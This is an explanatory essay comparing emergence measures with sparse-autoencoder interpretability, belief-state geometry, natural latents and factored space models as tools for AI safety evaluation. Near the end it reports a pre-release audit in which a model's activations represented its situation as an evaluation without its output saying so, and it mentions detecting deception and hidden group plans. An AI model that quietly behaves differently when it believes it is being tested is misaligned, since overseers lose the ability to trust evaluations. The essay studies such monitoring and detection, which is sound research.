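Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers have to look inside a language model's network to find out whether anything emerged, because a new skill may just be something that training put in. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system, since training adjusts each of its parts to fit a vast body of text. In a fluid, simple molecules following simple rules produce large-scale behaviour that nobody put there, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence.

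One of Krakauer and colleagues' examples is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, which looks like the kind of coarse description that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. But they considered the evidence incomplete, because another study had described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict legal moves.

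Of the measures in Spychala's field, dynamical independence comes closest to this standard, since it requires that the parts add nothing to forecasts of the macro variable. Psi does not require this. If some of the ten independent agents change their guesses faster than others, Psi can still be positive. But the individual guesses then improve forecasts of the total, so the total does not screen them off.

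Synergy is not enough either. If a network's task is to output whether two input bits differ, the inputs carry synergistic information about the answer however the network computes it. Screening off would also be more useful to a safety evaluator, who could predict the model's behaviour by monitoring only a few variables.

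## How does this approach differ from interpretability and natural abstractions?

Spychala doesn't appear to have published a comparison of emergence measures with interpretability or natural abstractions, so this one is not hers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the model's behaviour. Researchers on natural abstractions study which concepts we can expect different minds, including people and AI systems, to share. An emergence measure quantifies how a whole relates to its parts, but doesn't show what either of them means.

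| Approach | Input | Output | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence measures | A record of the parts over time and a macro variable | A number | Simulated systems and shuffled records |
| Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool | A model's activations on many texts | Thousands of features for people to label | Interventions on the model |
| Natural latents, the formal version of natural abstractions | A probability distribution over several observations and a candidate concept | Whether the concept will translate between minds | Mathematical proof |

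### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Many researchers think that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This idea is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the directions. Leaving aside a constant, it rewrites a list of activations, x, as

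x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z is that feature's strength. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. These autoencoders had 73,728 features and used about 80 to 320 at a time. After training, people or other models read the texts that activate a feature and label it.

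A label describes what a feature occurs with, which may not be what the feature does. To find out what it does, researchers intervene by setting the feature to zero (ablation), adding more of its direction (steering) or copying its value from another prompt (patching). In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

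They picked that example after the main analysis, but they also prove a general result. Ordinary prompts only show how a model responds to the activations those prompts produce. Two models could agree on all of these and still respond differently when an intervention pushes the activations to values that ordinary prompts never produce. Psi has the same limit when it is calculated from recordings, as the example of the three copied bits showed.

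With full access to a model, an evaluator could use gradients (how much the output changes for a tiny change in each activation) to choose which emergent variables to test by intervention. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output, and were right in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions from recordings were right in 17–35%.

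*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it will not deceive anyone. Korznikov and colleagues give reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders can achieve this. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

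On real models, autoencoders with some components kept at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precise edits to the model's behaviour. So an autoencoder can pass even a test that uses interventions without having learned the right features.

Large AI companies have become less ambitious about fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months,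 and on describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. Measures of emergence might help with such descriptions, because they compare levels.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about taking models apart, but he would do it without autoencoders. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are the natural units. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, an evaluator could use neurons as the parts in an emergence measure and have some idea what each part means.

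### Are single features the right parts?

Matthew Clarke, a fellow in the same PIBBSS cohort as Spychala, studied which autoencoder features are active together. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024), he reports that features co-occur more often than they would by chance, even in large autoencoders. According to PIBBSS, the distribution is heavy-tailed, so a small share of the co-occurrences are far stronger than the rest. In some clusters, the features jointly represent one thing, such as a token's position in a web address. Clarke found another cluster with separate features for the days of the week, plus one that showed whether the token began with a space.

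It is less clear whether people have to interpret such clusters as groups. In the 2024 talk, Clarke said that only some clusters can be understood one feature at a time. But his undated summary, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, reports that features remain largely interpretable individually, and that clusters become smaller and rarer as autoencoders get larger.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablating groups of features for countries, or for relations such as a country's capital, changed a model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together produced answers that combined both changes. These interventions are better evidence than co-occurrence alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that changes in the set of active features did not match how much people thought the meaning had changed,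 which is a reason not to treat a group as a simple list of concepts.

Emergence measures are also good at finding relations that co-occurrence misses. Suppose a model refuses a request when exactly one of two features is active, and each feature is active half the time, independently of the other. The features co-occur no more often than chance would predict, but all their information about the refusal is synergistic. An evaluator could use that synergy to decide which features to ablate together.

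### A structure that theory predicted

Researchers usually extract features and then ask what they mean. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead first calculated what a network ought to represent and then looked for it.

They trained a small transformer to predict tokens from a source with three hidden states. An ideal observer cannot see the current state, so it keeps a probability for each one. After a token x, it updates the probability of state j from the old probabilities b(i):

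b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

P(x, j | i) is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the observer's overall probability for x. The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It formed gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure had not created the fractal.

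Another source repeatedly emitted two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) but poorly matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This structure appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, not in any single layer. That could reflect synergy, or each layer could hold a different piece of the belief, and only a decomposition could distinguish the two.

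The belief state is a macro variable of the network's activations. An exact belief state would be dynamically independent, because it already includes everything that past tokens reveal about the next one. The network computes its activations from those same tokens, so the activations cannot improve a forecast of the next belief. The belief state also resembles the coarse internal description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it to update its beliefs. Their sources had only three to five hidden states. A full belief state for natural language would not fit into a model's activations, so the model would have to compress it in ways that the theory does not yet predict.

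### Natural latents

*Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of John Wentworth's research programme, distinguishes the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, develop the mathematics. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables (quantities that nobody observes directly). Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

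- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural across separate chunks of the gas. It can be estimated from any one chunk, and once it is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about those of another.

If Λ is natural and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, his latent must contain Λ, because it must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ. Conversely, Alice can only be sure of a translation if her latent can be read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, because Bob could use either one as his latent, and each trivially satisfies mediation.

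The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

Natural latents could be useful for AI safety because, if a human concept is natural, any AI that makes the same predictions and whose own latents satisfy mediation must contain that concept in some form. But natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell don't look for any inside a trained network.

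### The toy systems again

Two of the earlier toy systems, the two bits with a constant parity (b) and the three copies of one bit (c), show how natural latents differ from causally emergent variables.

| Macro variable | Psi | Natural across the parts? | Natural across time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in (b) | 1 | No | Yes |
| Copied bit in (c) | −2 | Yes | Yes |

Any copy in (c) reveals the shared bit, and once that bit is known, the copies give no further information about one another. The parity in (b) fails both conditions, because it can't be recovered if one of the bits is missing, and once it is known, each bit determines the other.

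The conflict is general. Rosas and colleagues proved that a variable cannot be causally emergent if any single part reveals it, which rules out any exact natural latent across the parts. Approximate natural latents are almost as restricted. With ten parts and a macro variable that predicts 1 bit of its own future, Psi can be positive only if a single part, on average, leaves more than 0.9 bits of the variable unknown. So a search for natural latents and a search for high Psi would choose different macro variables. Natural latents suit an evaluator who wants concepts that people and an AI can both use, while high Psi suits one who worries about a plan that no single agent in a group reveals.

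The conflict disappears if X₁ is the whole system now and X₂ is the whole system later. The parity is then a natural latent, because it can be computed from either state and the rest is random. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which one component of a system persists while everything else gets scrambled. In system (a), where the first bit becomes the XOR of both, the natural latent across one step is the XOR of the current bits, which equals the first bit of the next state. Psi for the XOR is 0, so a search for natural latents would find a link that Psi misses.

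### Factored Space Models

Causal graphs, the standard way to draw causes and effects, handle macro variables badly. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which Y is the average of some micro variables X, and Z is Y plus noise. Once Y is known, also knowing X doesn't help predict Z. Knowing Y doesn't help either if X is already known, because X determines Y. In general, no causal graph can represent both of these independences along with the dependence of Z on X and Y.

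Magdalena Wache, another 2024 PIBBSS fellow, worked on an alternative, Factored Space Models, which describe every possible state as a combination of independent factors. Each variable has a "history", which is essentially the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent whatever probabilities the factors have.

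If the factors are two fair bits, their parity is statistically independent of each bit but not structurally independent of either, because its history includes both. Suppose the bits in (b) are 1 nine times in ten instead of half the time. Each bit then carries some information about the parity, and Psi falls from 1 to about 0.26, although the histories don't change. A Factored Space Model could help an evaluator tell a change in a system's structure from a change in its probabilities. It doesn't measure how strong a relation is, and Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability only as an application that interests them.

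### What each approach could add

Interpretability has the best record in safety work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Emergence measures and natural latents have no comparable result.

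Natural latents offer a guarantee that would hold for AI systems nobody has built yet, if their conditions are met. Emergence measures can detect relations that are invisible in any one part.

An evaluator could combine the approaches by searching for natural latents across time, using PhiID to see whether the parts carry each latent redundantly or synergistically, and then intervening to find out what each latent does. Shai and colleagues' small transformers would be a good test case because the correct belief state is known for every input. Researchers could check whether the search finds the belief state, and whether an emergence measure ranks it above randomly chosen macro variables.
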